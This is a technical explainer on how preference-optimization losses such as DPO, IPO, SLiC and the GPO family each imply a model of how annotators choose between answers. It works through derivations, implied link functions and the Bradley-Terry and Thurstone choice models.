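# What preference optimization losses assume about the people who label the data

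## How does a training loss contain a picture of the annotator?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example holds a prompt, two answers and a label that records which answer an annotator preferred. Training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older method that also uses such comparisons.

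Training minimizes a loss function. DPO's loss measures how improbable the recorded labels are, so computing it requires an assumption about how often annotators pick the better answer, depending on how much better it is. Many variants of DPO change the loss formula, which usually implies a different assumption about how annotators choose.

DPO is still in common use. *WildTrace* (2026) lists it with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as the three main parts of modern post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on raw text. The annotator, which here means whatever produces the label, is often a machine. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the open model OLMo 3 learned partly from 125,000 pairs in which a large model (Qwen3-32B) wrote every preferred answer and a small one (Qwen3-0.6B)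 wrote every rejected answer. Nobody compared the two answers, and the labels rely on a rule of thumb that the larger model writes better. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how the company Mistral samples two answers from the model in training and uses a reward model to rank them.

### From a reward to a loss

RLHF begins with a model that has already learned to follow instructions from examples. A frozen copy of it serves as the reference model, written π_ref. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward function r to the comparisons, which gives each answer a single number for its quality. They then train the model π to maximise

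average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers y that the trained model gives, and it is zero only when the two models are identical. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty by saying that the reward function is accurate only for answers like those it was fitted on, and that the model may otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

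DPO gets from this objective to a loss on pairs in four steps. Everything below is for one fixed prompt.

1. **Find the best model for a given reward.** Dividing the objective by −β turns it into the average of log π(y) − log(π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β)), which training should now minimise. Let Z be the sum of π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, and let π\*(y) = π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β)/Z, which is a proper probability distribution. The quantity to minimise is then KL(π ‖ π\*) − log Z. Since Z does not depend on π, the minimum lies at π = π\*. The best model is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward.

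2. **Solve for the reward.** Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. An answer's reward is, up to a constant, how much more probable the best model makes it than the reference model did. The constant is the trouble, because nobody can sum over all possible answers.

3. **Bring in the annotator.** The Bradley-Terry model sets the probability that an annotator prefers y⁺ to y⁻ at σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where σ(t) = 1/(1+e^(−t)) is the logistic function. Only the difference in reward matters, so β log Z cancels.

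4. **Fit the labels.** Put the model in training in the place of π\*, and choose its parameters so that the recorded labels are as probable as possible. This is maximum likelihood. In practice it means minimising the average of minus the log-probability of each label, known as the log loss.

The result for one pair is

−log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)) ] ).

No separate reward function remains. Rafailov and colleagues proved that this loses no generality, because for every reward function there is a model whose log-ratios reproduce it up to a constant for each prompt. That constant affects neither the annotator's choices nor which model is best.

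The expression inside σ will recur throughout, so it needs a name. The margin u is β times the difference between the two log-ratios, preferred minus rejected. It is positive when the model agrees with the label, and p = σ(u) is the probability that a DPO-trained model gives to the label. As a function of the margin the DPO loss is

f(u) = log(1 + e^(−u)).

### What one label does

At the start of training, the model equals its reference, so both log-ratios are zero, which gives u = 0 and p = 0.5. The slope of the loss is f′(u) = −(1 − p), which is −0.5 at this point. The size of the slope is the gradient weight, which is how hard the label pushes on the margin.

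| Margin u | Probability of the label p | Loss f(u) | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 4.02 | 0.98 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Suppose that β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, and that training on other pairs has raised the log-probability of answer A by 5 and lowered that of answer B by 15. Shifts of this size are possible in a long answer because its log-probability is a sum over all its tokens. The log-ratios now differ by 20. If the next label favours A, then u = 0.1 × 20 = 2 and the update has weight 0.12. If it favours B, then u = −2 and the update goes the other way with weight 0.88, about seven times as large. DPO therefore gives the most weight to labels that contradict the model, which is useful when the model is wrong but harmful when the label is wrong. Rafailov and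 colleagues found that the language model could degenerate when trained with a version that lacked this weighting.

The loss pushes the model to widen the margin between the preferred and rejected answers. It doesn't require the preferred answer to become more probable, because the margin also grows when both answers become less probable and the rejected one falls faster.

### The annotator as a noisy judge

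Step 3 brought in the logistic function without justification. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces it to Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1928 to rate chess players; Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Of the many justifications the paper collects, the most relevant here goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who proposed in 1927 that a judge perceives the strength of each item with some error and picks the item that seems stronger.

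The annotator sees each response's reward plus noise, r(y₁) + ε₁ and r(y₂) + ε₂, and chooses y₁ when the first sum is larger. That happens when ε₂ − ε₁ is smaller than r(y₁) − r(y₂), so the probability of choosing y₁ is the cumulative distribution function of the noise difference, evaluated at the reward difference. Economists call this a random utility model. The function that turns a reward difference into a choice probability is called the link. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the link as encoding the noise in the comparison. Gaussian errors give Thurstone's model, whose link is the normal distribution function Φ. If the errors instead follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, their difference is logistic, which gives the Bradley-Terry model.

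Hamilton and colleagues report an argument that W. A. Thompson and J. Singh made in 1967 for why a judge's errors might follow a Gumbel distribution. Suppose an impression is built from many small stimuli. If the judge averages them, the impression is approximately Gaussian, but if the strongest stimulus decides, it follows an extreme-value distribution, typically the Gumbel. Loosely, the Thurstone model assumes an annotator who weighs the whole answer, while the Bradley-Terry model assumes one who goes by its most striking feature.

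The Bradley-Terry and Gaussian models of the annotator are hard to tell apart on ordinary data, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the fitted models are usually very similar. They differ more when the gap in reward between two answers is large. Dividing the reward difference by 1.7 before applying Φ makes it track σ closely in the middle of the curve. Even with this scaling, at an unscaled difference of 8, the Bradley-Terry annotator picks the worse answer about once in 3,000 comparisons, and the Gaussian annotator less than once in 700,000.

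Bradley-Terry also implies that preference odds multiply. If annotators prefer A to B at odds of 3 to 1, and B to C at 2 to 1, they must prefer A to C at 6 to 1. Anyone could check this against repeated judgments.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out the assumptions the Bradley-Terry model makes about annotation. Every answer has a fixed true utility. Each annotator adds a personal bias to it and then chooses without randomness. The difference between the biases on two answers follows the same logistic distribution for every prompt and every pair. The noise therefore comes from differences between annotators, whereas Thurstone attributed it to variation in one person's perception. Both accounts lead to the same formula, and one label per pair is not enough data to tell them apart.

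Requiring the noise to be the same everywhere is a strong assumption. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) relaxes it by giving each prompt its own noise scale q, which makes the choice probability σ(reward difference / q). The labels then determine only the ratio of the reward difference to q. A 70% preference may come from a small gap in quality that annotators judge carefully or a large gap that they judge carelessly. DPO fixes the scale at 1 for every prompt, so it treats careless judging as a small difference in quality.

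A wrong picture of the annotator can produce a bad model even when every label is sincere. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) simulated two annotators, one who liked iced coffee and one who liked hot coffee, and pooled their choices without recording who made each one. A model fitted as if a single Bradley-Terry annotator had made all the choices learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator liked.

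### Why the log loss recovers the right probability

Suppose annotators prefer answer A to answer B with probability q, and the model predicts p. The expected log loss is −q log p − (1−q) log(1−p). This equals KL(q ‖ p), the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the annotators' choice probabilities (q, 1−q) to the model's (p, 1−p), plus a term that depends only on q, which training cannot change. Maximising likelihood is therefore equivalent to minimising this divergence, which is smallest when p = q. Dumoulin and colleagues build their account of preference learning on this equivalence.

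The gradient weights lead to the same result. A fraction q of the labels are for A, and each raises the margin with weight 1 − p. The remaining 1 − q are for B, and each lowers it with weight p. These effects cancel when q(1 − p) = (1 − q)p, which simplifies to p = q. At q = 0.7, the margin settles at about 0.85.

A loss is called proper if its expected value is lowest when the predicted probability p equals the true probability q. Log loss is proper, and so is squared error, whose expected value q(1−p)² + (1−q)p² has derivative 2(p−q), which is zero at p = q. Absolute error is not proper. Its expected value, q(1−p) + (1−q)p, is linear in p, so at q = 0.7 the best prediction is p = 1, which represents a 70% preference as certain.

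Properness concerns averages over many labels, but preference datasets rarely contain many labels for the same pair. Sun and colleagues point out that developers typically compare a given answer with another only once. When a pair has a single label, the observed frequency is 1, and no finite margin minimises the DPO loss. Sharing parameters across all pairs and stopping training then limit the margin.

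In *Composite Binary Losses*, Reid and Williamson (2009) split a loss on real-valued scores into a proper loss on probabilities and a link that converts scores into probabilities. They proved that a differentiable loss on margins can be proper under only one link, unless the loss has flat stretches. The shape of f therefore determines the choice behaviour under which its predictions can be read as probabilities. For DPO's f, that link is σ, so the Bradley-Terry annotator can be recovered from the loss alone.

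### Three choices in one formula

A DPO-style objective combines three decisions, each of which determines part of the loss −log σ(β × difference of log-ratios). The log-ratios come from the regulariser, the penalty that keeps the trained model close to the reference model. The σ is the link. The outer −log comes from the fitting divergence, which measures the mismatch between predicted and observed choices.

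A developer can change the annotator's noise, the penalty or the fitting loss independently. Gaussian noise in the annotator's perception would turn the loss into −log Φ(u). A different penalty would make the reward in step 2 some other function of the probability ratio. Fitting by squared error would give (1 − σ(u))², which leaves the Bradley-Terry model of the annotator unchanged but gives surprising labels much less weight. At u = −4, the gradient weight is 0.03, compared with 0.98 for DPO.

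The decisions are easy to confuse because in DPO they are all tied to the log loss. In *DPO Unchained*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe that the logistic function is the natural link for the log loss and that the Kullback-Leibler divergence is the divergence the log loss generates. Their general framework separates these parts into two proper losses and a function that describes human choice. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, also treat the preference model and the regulariser as independent design choices.

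The Kullback-Leibler divergence appears twice in DPO, for two unrelated purposes. As the fitting divergence, it compares the annotators' choices with the model's predictions, over two possible outcomes. As the regulariser, it compares the trained model with the reference model, over every answer the trained model might give. DPO training estimates only the fitting divergence. The regulariser enters through the formula for the best model, and Raheja and Pochhi stress that its constraint holds only at the optimum. During training, the loss is computed from the answers in the dataset, and no term in it measures how far the model has drifted on all the others.

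## What choice behaviour does each loss imply?

Rafailov and colleagues started from assumptions about the annotator and derived a loss, but a developer can also start from a loss and work out which annotator it suits. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) provides a range of losses that can be examined this way. Its framework, GPO, treats each preference label as the answer to a binary classification problem. Statisticians have studied losses for such problems for decades, and many of these losses are functions f of a score that is positive when the classifier agrees with the label. GPO replaces that score with the margin u.

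Three choices of f give methods that already existed. The function log(1 + e^(−u)) gives DPO, (1 − u)² gives IPO (identity preference optimisation), and max(0, 1 − u) gives SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration). Tang and colleagues add three choices that had no counterpart in preference training: the exponential loss e^(−u), from the AdaBoost algorithm; the truncated quadratic loss max(0, 1 − u)²; and the Savage loss 1/(1 + e^u)².

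The first two steps of DPO's derivation still hold when f changes. Tang and colleagues prove that minimising any such loss over models gives the same result as fitting a reward function with f and then finding the best model for that reward under the Kullback-Leibler penalty. Only the treatment of the annotator differs. Tang and colleagues say they assume nothing about how annotators choose, but each f still links a margin to a choice probability.

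### From a loss to a choice probability

Suppose annotators prefer answer A to answer B with probability P, and let u be the model's margin in favour of A. A label for A costs f(u) and a label for B costs f(−u), so the expected loss is

P f(u) + (1 − P) f(−u).

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives P f′(u) = (1 − P) f′(−u), and therefore

P = f′(−u) / (f′(u) + f′(−u)).

The right-hand side depends only on the margin u and gives the share of labels for A that would make training settle at u. This function is the implied link, the explicit form of the unique link in Reid and Williamson's theorem. Swapping the two answers turns u into −u and P into 1 − P, so every implied link equals one half when the margin is zero.

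The derivation needs a differentiable f, and the point where the derivative is zero must be a minimum. A convex f with a negative slope at zero meets the second requirement. Tang and colleagues require f′(0) < 0 because it puts the best margin on the side of the majority.

The derivation also assumes that the model can set each pair's margin independently, which is much less plausible. A DPO-style model gives each answer one log-ratio, so the margin of A over C must equal the margin of A over B plus that of B over C. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) study the error this causes under the log loss in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. If margins could be set independently, the best margin for each pair would be the log-odds log(P/(1−P)). One score per answer can reproduce those log-odds only if they add up along every chain of answers, which is the Bradley-Terry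 rule that odds multiply. Circular preferences violate this condition, and preferences with a consistent ranking can too. If 75% of annotators prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C and 75% prefer A to C, all three log-odds are 1.10, but one score per answer would require the log-odds of A over C to be 2.20. Wills and colleagues show that a larger network does not remove this error.

If annotators choose according to the link a loss implies, applied to a difference in reward, then the best margin for each pair, fitted separately, equals that difference. These margins are consistent across pairs, since the margin of A over B plus the margin of B over C equals the margin of A over C. A flexible enough model with enough labels can therefore match all of them and recover the reward. If the annotators' link has a different shape, the model generally has to compromise between pairs.

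### Three losses for a Bradley-Terry annotator

For DPO, f′(u) = −σ(−u), so the formula gives σ(u)/(σ(−u) + σ(u)). The denominator is 1, which leaves σ(u), as it should.

For the exponential loss, f′(u) = −e^(−u), and the formula gives e^u/(e^(−u) + e^u) = σ(2u). The annotator again follows the Bradley-Terry model, but with twice the slope. A margin of 1 corresponds to a preference probability of 88%, compared with 73% under DPO.

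With p = σ(u), the Savage loss 1/(1 + e^u)² becomes (1 − p)², the squared error on probabilities from the previous section. Its slope in u is −2p(1 − p)², and the formula gives p, so the implied link is σ(u).

Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos invented this loss in 2008, in *On the Design of Loss Functions for Classification*, to make classifiers less sensitive to outliers. They set the lowest expected loss achievable when the true probability is P to P(1 − P), as in least squares, chose a logistic link, and derived the f that has both properties. Their version contains e^(2u) instead of e^u, which gives the link σ(2u), so copying the formula from one source and β from the other makes the effective β wrong by a factor of two.

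Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos also stress that the loss is not convex, although Tang and colleagues list it among losses they describe as convex. The implied link holds even without convexity, because squared error on probabilities is a proper loss.

### Squared loss and the annotator who becomes certain

IPO's loss (1 − u)² has slope −2(1 − u), and the formula gives

P = (1 + u)/2,

which is a straight line. A margin of 0 stands for an even split, 0.5 for a 75% preference and 1 for unanimity. In the language of random utility, the noise in the comparison follows a uniform distribution between −1 and 1. An annotator of this kind never picks the worse answer once the gap in reward exceeds 1. A Bradley-Terry annotator, by contrast, always keeps some chance of error, however large the gap.

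DPO assumes the Bradley-Terry model, while IPO corresponds to uniform noise in labellers' choices, and this difference explains much of IPO's behaviour. If every label favours A over B, Bradley-Terry implies an infinite reward gap, so DPO has no finite best margin. Under uniform noise, a gap of 1 is enough to explain unanimous labels, so IPO's best margin is 1.

Uniform noise is an odd account of perception, though. Thurstone's judge perceives each answer with its own error, and the noise in the comparison is the difference between the two errors. If the errors are independent and have the same distribution, their difference is always more concentrated near zero than elsewhere, so it cannot be uniform. IPO's annotator would therefore have to misjudge the comparison as a whole rather than each answer separately.

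Above a margin of 1, the line gives probabilities greater than 1. No mixture of labels puts the minimum of the squared loss there, because the best margin, 2P − 1, never exceeds 1. A model can still reach such a margin during training. Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* that a label for an answer then pulls the margin back towards 1, so at a margin of 3, another label for A reduces A's lead.

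Bareilles and colleagues also describe a family of models that explains this pull. In their generalised Bradley-Terry models, an annotator can report a number c for how much better one answer is. If the reports scatter around the true difference in reward, u, with Gaussian error, maximum likelihood gives the loss ½(u − c)², up to a constant. IPO corresponds to setting c = 1 for every label. On this reading, the loss treats each click as a noisy measurement of the reward gap with a value of 1, so a lead of 3 would be too large. But an annotator who only picked the better answer did not report how much better it was.

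The truncated quadratic loss removes the pull because it is flat beyond 1. Between −1 and 1 it has the same slopes as the squared loss, so P follows the same straight line. Beyond 1, f′(u) is zero and the formula gives P = 1. The loss therefore implies the complete uniform-noise annotator, including the certainty beyond a finite gap. But a unanimous preference then determines only that the margin is at least 1, which is why Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos list no link for this loss.

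### Where IPO's squared loss came from

Uniform noise played no part in the invention of IPO. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted a method that did not depend on the Bradley-Terry model at all. They wrote down the objective

average of Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)) − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y comes from the model in training, y′ comes from a fixed distribution μ of comparison answers, and P(y ≻ y′) is the probability that an annotator prefers y. The number τ has the role that β has in RLHF. Ψ can be any function that never decreases, and it sets how much a rise in the probability of winning is worth.

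Setting Ψ to the log-odds recovers DPO. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that y is preferred to y′ are r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant, so the objective matches RLHF's up to a constant.

Log-odds are a problem here because they have no upper limit. Raising a win probability from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31. If y always beats y′, the optimal model never produces y′, whatever the value of τ. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note that small samples will often create such cases by chance. If labellers prefer one answer 80% of the time, three labels will all favour it about half the time.

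They therefore chose the identity, Ψ(q) = q, which gave IPO its name. The worth of an answer is now its average win rate against answers from μ, which cannot exceed 1. The same algebra as in DPO's first two steps shows that, for the best model, the difference in log-ratios between two answers is the difference in their win rates divided by τ. Nobody observes the win rates, but the paper proves that training can use single labels in their place. After some simplification, each labelled pair contributes

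(difference of log-ratios − 1/(2τ))².

With β = 2τ this is (u − 1)² up to a constant factor, the form in which GPO includes it.

Suppose there are only two answers, y₁ always beats y₂, and the reference model gives them equal probability. If comparing an answer with itself counts as half a win, the average win rates are 3/4 for y₁ and 1/4 for y₂. IPO's best model then produces y₁ with probability σ(0.5/τ), which is 62% at τ = 1 and 99% at τ = 0.1. DPO's best model always produces y₁, whatever the value of τ.

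With only two answers, IPO's derivation and the implied link both give a margin of 2P − 1, but with more answers they can differ. In a four-answer example that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use, annotators prefer the first answer to the second 99% of the time, the second to the third 75%, and the third to the first 75%. The fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time. If μ is uniform, the first three answers have average win rates of 0.50, 0.38 and 0.44. IPO's margin of the first over the second is then 0.24, which corresponds to a 62% preference under the linear link, although the true preference is 99%. Its margin of the first over the third is 0.12, which favours the first even though annotators prefer the third 75% of the time.

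IPO is meant to produce this result, because its objective is to win often on average. But it means that the margin on a pair is not a reliable estimate of how annotators would judge that pair. Tang and colleagues report a theorem that convex losses with f′(0) < 0 recover the majority's side when the model can judge every pair freely. They conjecture that this carries over to models with one score per answer when the Bradley-Terry model roughly holds. The Bradley-Terry model does not hold for the circle among the first three answers.

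### Hinge loss keeps only the majority

SLiC's loss has a corner at u = 1, so the formula does not apply there and the expected loss needs a direct look. For margins between −1 and 1 it is

P(1 − u) + (1 − P)(1 + u) = 1 − (2P − 1)u,

a straight line that falls as u rises if P is above one half. The minimum is at u = 1, whether 51% of annotators prefer A or 99% do. If P is below one half, the minimum is at −1, and at exactly one half every margin in between is equally good. The trained model can therefore reveal which answer has the majority but not how large the majority is.

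Reid and Williamson reach the same conclusion by rounding off the corner, so that the loss has a slope everywhere and the formula applies. For example, under the rounded loss log(1 + e^(10(1−u)))/10, which is already close to the hinge, a margin of 0.5 corresponds to a preference of 50.2%. As the curve approaches the hinge, the preference implied by any margin inside the interval approaches 50%. Taken literally, this describes an annotator who chooses at random when the gap is below 1 and is certain when it is above 1. Real annotators are unlikely to behave this way, so it is more sensible to say that the hinge loss has no usable link.

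This was no concern to the inventors of the method. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, adapted an earlier technique that made a model's probabilities follow the similarity of its outputs to a reference text, and they replaced similarity with human preference. Their loss on one pair is

max(0, δ − log π(y⁺) + log π(y⁻)) − λ log π(y\*),

where y\* is a target text, δ is the required lead and λ is a weight. The last term keeps the model close to its starting point by rewarding ordinary imitation.

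GPO's version drops the imitation term and replaces the log-probabilities with log-ratios to the reference model. In the original, with δ = 1 as in the experiments, a pair has no effect once the preferred text is 2.7 times as probable as the rejected one, and some pairs may meet that condition before training begins. In GPO's version, every pair starts at a margin of zero, so every pair has an effect at first. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the log-ratio form under the name SLiC-HF and shows that TRL, a software library for training language models, offers it as the option "hinge".

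SLiC-HF worked even though its hinge loss discards the strength of preferences. Zhao and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and asked human raters to pick the best of four summaries for each of 100 posts. The raters chose the SLiC-HF summary 73% of the time, over a human-written one and two from models trained by imitation. In a separate test, raters preferred SLiC-HF summaries to those of a larger RLHF model by 66% to 34%. The methods compared differed in much besides the loss, so the results do not show that the hinge was the reason.

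### Starting from Gaussian noise

For Thurstone's annotator, it is simpler to start with the noise and derive the loss. Gaussian noise gives the loss −log Φ(u), where Φ is what statisticians call the probit link. Sun and colleagues derive this link for preference labels by assuming that the difference between an annotator's biases on two answers is Gaussian.

The formula gives the same result. If φ is the normal density, the slope of the loss is −φ(u)/Φ(u). Because φ(u) = φ(−u), the density cancels in the formula, leaving Φ(u). The same cancellation occurs for any noise with a symmetric density, so the negative logarithm of the resulting link is a loss that implies that link. For uniform noise, this loss is −log((1 + u)/2), which implies the same choice behaviour as IPO but goes to infinity as the margin falls to −1.

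For each loss, the table gives the implied link function and the predicted share of annotators who prefer the favoured answer at three margins.

| Loss | f(u) | Implied link | Annotator | u = 0.5 | u = 1 | u = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−u)) | σ(u) | Bradley-Terry: errors become rare but never stop | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^u)² | σ(u) | The same | 62% | 73% | 88% |
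| Exponential | e^(−u) | σ(2u) | Bradley-Terry with half the noise | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| Probit | −log Φ(u) | Φ(u) | Gaussian noise: large errors are much rarer | 69% | 84% | 98% |
| Squared (IPO) | (1 − u)² | (1 + u)/2, from −1 to 1 | Uniform noise: certain at a gap of 1 | 75% | 100% | none |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − u)² | The same line, flat beyond ±1 | Uniform noise: certain from a gap of 1 upwards | 75% | 100% | 100% |
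| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − u) | No usable link | Only the majority's side is recoverable | – | – | – |

### Why the slope cannot be told apart from β

Much of the variation between these rows is in scale. The margin is β times the difference d between two log-ratios. Suppose the annotator's link is G(k × difference in reward), where a larger k means a more discerning annotator. The choice probability is then G(kβd), so the loss depends on k and β only through their product. Setting β = 0.1 for an annotator with k = 2 gives exactly the same loss as setting β = 0.2 for an annotator with k = 1.

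Preference labels therefore cannot determine β. Suppose 88% of annotators prefer A to B. DPO fits this with a margin of 2, which means d = 20 if β = 0.1 and d = 40 if β = 0.05. Both models predict the 88% rate exactly, but the second has moved twice as far from the reference model. β is the strength of a penalty in the derivation, and it also sets how much noise the loss attributes to annotators per unit of log-ratio.

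Kallus (2025) generalizes this point in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* by leaving the link unknown. No amount of data can then separate the true β from the link. Kallus therefore fixes a limit on divergence from the reference model instead of fixing β. Training then needs to find the log-ratios only up to a common factor, and the developer scales them until the divergence reaches the limit.

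The confounding also complicates comparisons between losses. Tang and colleagues show that, close to the reference model, every smooth loss behaves like IPO with β multiplied by f″(0) and divided by the size of f′(0). Differentiating the implied link shows that this factor is twice the link's slope at zero. It is 1/2 for the log and Savage losses and 1 for the exponential loss, so DPO with β = 0.1 starts out like IPO with β = 0.05. Changing the loss while keeping β fixed can therefore change the assumed noise level as well as the shape of the noise. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the best β differed between losses.

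If the margins are rescaled so that all links have DPO's slope at zero, the links differ only in shape. At a DPO margin of 1, the logistic and Gaussian annotators each pick the better answer 73% of the time, and the uniform annotator picks it 75% of the time. At a margin of 2, the figures are 88% for the logistic annotator, 90% for the Gaussian and 100% for the uniform.

Labels can reveal the shape, given three or more answers to the same prompt. Kallus proves this, provided the comparisons cover enough different gaps. It works because the margin of A over C must equal the margin of A over B plus the margin of B over C, and only stretching the whole scale by the same factor preserves these sums. If 75% of annotators prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, then whatever β is, a Bradley-Terry annotator must prefer A to C 90% of the time, a Gaussian one 91%, and IPO's uniform one 100%. A few dozen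 repeated judgments of A against C could rule out the uniform annotator, but separating the other two would take many thousands.

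## Can a preference loss do without an annotator model?

If every loss implies a link, a developer who picks a loss also picks a model of the annotator. Zhou and colleagues disagree. They prove that any strictly decreasing margin loss is compatible with any strictly increasing link, and conclude that the human choice model "vanishes". They write that designers of DPO-style methods "can completely forget the human choice part". The theorem is correct, but the conclusion does not follow for losses as preference training uses them.

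### A weaker theory of choice

Zhou and colleagues still need some theory of how people choose, but theirs is much weaker than the Bradley-Terry model. They adapt a framework that Doignon and Falmagne published in 1974. The original framework requires an option for every intermediate choice probability, which no finite set of answers can provide, so Zhou and colleagues add lotteries. A lottery shows the annotator answer A with some probability and answer B otherwise. If A beats C 90% of the time and B beats C 40% of the time, a lottery that shows A with probability 0.4 beats C 60% of the time.

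Annotators may also abstain, so the probabilities of picking A and picking B can add up to less than 1. Some rules limit abstention. Annotators never abstain between two copies of the same answer, and if they readily choose the zoo over the library and the maze over the library, they must also be willing to choose between the zoo and the maze.

The most important condition is monotonicity. If annotators prefer A to B at least as strongly as D to E, and B to C at least as strongly as E to F, they must also prefer A to C at least as strongly as D to F. From these conditions, Zhou and colleagues derive a score s for every answer and a strictly increasing function G such that annotators pick A over B with probability G(s(A) − s(B)). G can have almost any shape, so the theory does not specify the form of the noise.

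### The missing half of the loss

A proper loss for a two-way outcome consists of two cost functions. Let p be the predicted probability that A wins, c_A(p) the cost if A wins and c_B(p) the cost if B wins. For smooth cost functions, the average cost can be lowest at the true probability only if

p c_A′(p) + (1 − p) c_B′(p) = 0.

Given one of the two functions, this equation determines the other up to a constant. The theorem applies this to any strictly decreasing f and any strictly increasing link G. Setting c_A(G(u)) = f(u) means that the loss is f(u) when A wins and the margin in favour of A is u. Solving for c_B then always gives a strictly proper loss.

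For example, the exponential loss e^(−u) on its own implies the link σ(2u), but it can be paired with σ(u) instead. The loss is e^(−u) when A wins, and the equation gives a loss of u when B wins. If 80% of annotators prefer A, the average loss is 0.8e^(−u) + 0.2u. It is lowest at u = 1.39, where σ(u) correctly gives 80%.

Preference training never uses c_B, however. It applies f whichever answer wins, so the loss when B wins is f(−u) = e^u instead of u. The average loss becomes 0.8e^(−u) + 0.2e^u, which is lowest at u = 0.69, where σ(u) is only 67%. Recovering the 80% requires σ(2u), the link that the exponential loss implies.

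The same happens with any differentiable loss. Leaving abstention aside, training matches the theorem's proper loss only if c_B(G(u)) equals f(−u) up to a constant. Differentiating this condition and using the equation above gives

G(u) / (1 − G(u)) = f′(−u) / f′(u),

which is the implied link again. DPO meets the condition because its two cost functions are mirror images.

A developer could use both halves by putting the two answers in random order. If m is the margin in favour of the winner, the loss would be e^(−m) when the winner comes first and −m when it comes second. The average loss per label would then be (e^(−m) − m)/2. This changes the implied link to σ(m), but only by changing the loss.

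### What the theorem does permit

Zhou and colleagues are more convincing when they criticize how researchers justify their losses. Many papers still appeal to the Bradley-Terry model after changing the formula derived from it, and others give no account of human choice. The theorem shows that a strictly decreasing loss need not conflict with a coherent theory of choice. A chatbot also only has to write answers, and nobody uses it to estimate preference probabilities. A developer can therefore reasonably pick the loss that trains best and treat the implied link as a by-product. This is risky because the link also affects the size of the margins, and so how far the model moves from its reference.

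A loss on recorded choices determines only how those choices split, so it also leaves open how often annotators abstain. If annotators pick A 72% of the time, pick B 18% of the time and abstain otherwise, 80% of the recorded labels favour A. The labels would look the same if nobody abstained and annotators picked A 80% of the time.

The theorem also covers non-convex losses, because f only has to be decreasing everywhere. IPO's squared loss does not qualify, since it rises beyond a margin of 1. In what they call a toy experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with a non-convex loss that equals e^(−u) at margins above log(2/a) and levels off at a as the margin falls below that point. A language model compared its answers with those of a model trained on the plain exponential loss. The model trained on the non-convex loss won 53.0% of comparisons at a = 3,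 54.5% at a = 6 and 44.6% at a = 10. These are averages over two runs, so they are weak evidence of an advantage.

Even this loss implies an annotator. At a = 6, the link equals σ(2u) until it reaches 90% at a margin of 1.10, and it stays at 90% for every larger margin. From that point on, the implied annotator picks the worse answer one time in ten, however bad it is. The link's maximum is 69% at a = 3 and 96% at a = 10. Changing a therefore changes the assumed annotator's error rate, which may be a good reason to change it.

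### Labels without an annotator

In one situation DPO needs no theory of human choice, because the way the data arise guarantees the Bradley-Terry model. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, consider preferred answers drawn from one distribution, p₊, and rejected answers drawn independently from another, p₋. A record with A preferred and B rejected then has probability p₊(A)p₋(B), and the reverse record has probability p₊(B)p₋(A). The odds are the ratio of these products, so the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, with reward

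r(y) = log(p₊(y) / p₋(y)).

In the OLMo 3 pairs, a large model wrote every preferred answer and a small model wrote every rejected one. This is close to the design above, provided that no filter selected the answers jointly. The reward then measures how much more likely the large model is than the small model to write a given answer. Whether it also measures quality depends on the rule of thumb behind the labels, that the larger model writes the better answer.

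Pukdee and colleagues also prove a converse, that whenever preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, some pair of independent sources would produce the same choice probabilities. A good Bradley-Terry fit is therefore not evidence that anyone compared the answers.

### One score per answer

Every link in Zhou and colleagues' framework takes a difference of scores as its input, so changing the link cannot remove the assumption that preferences depend on such a difference. Three answers are enough to test this assumption.

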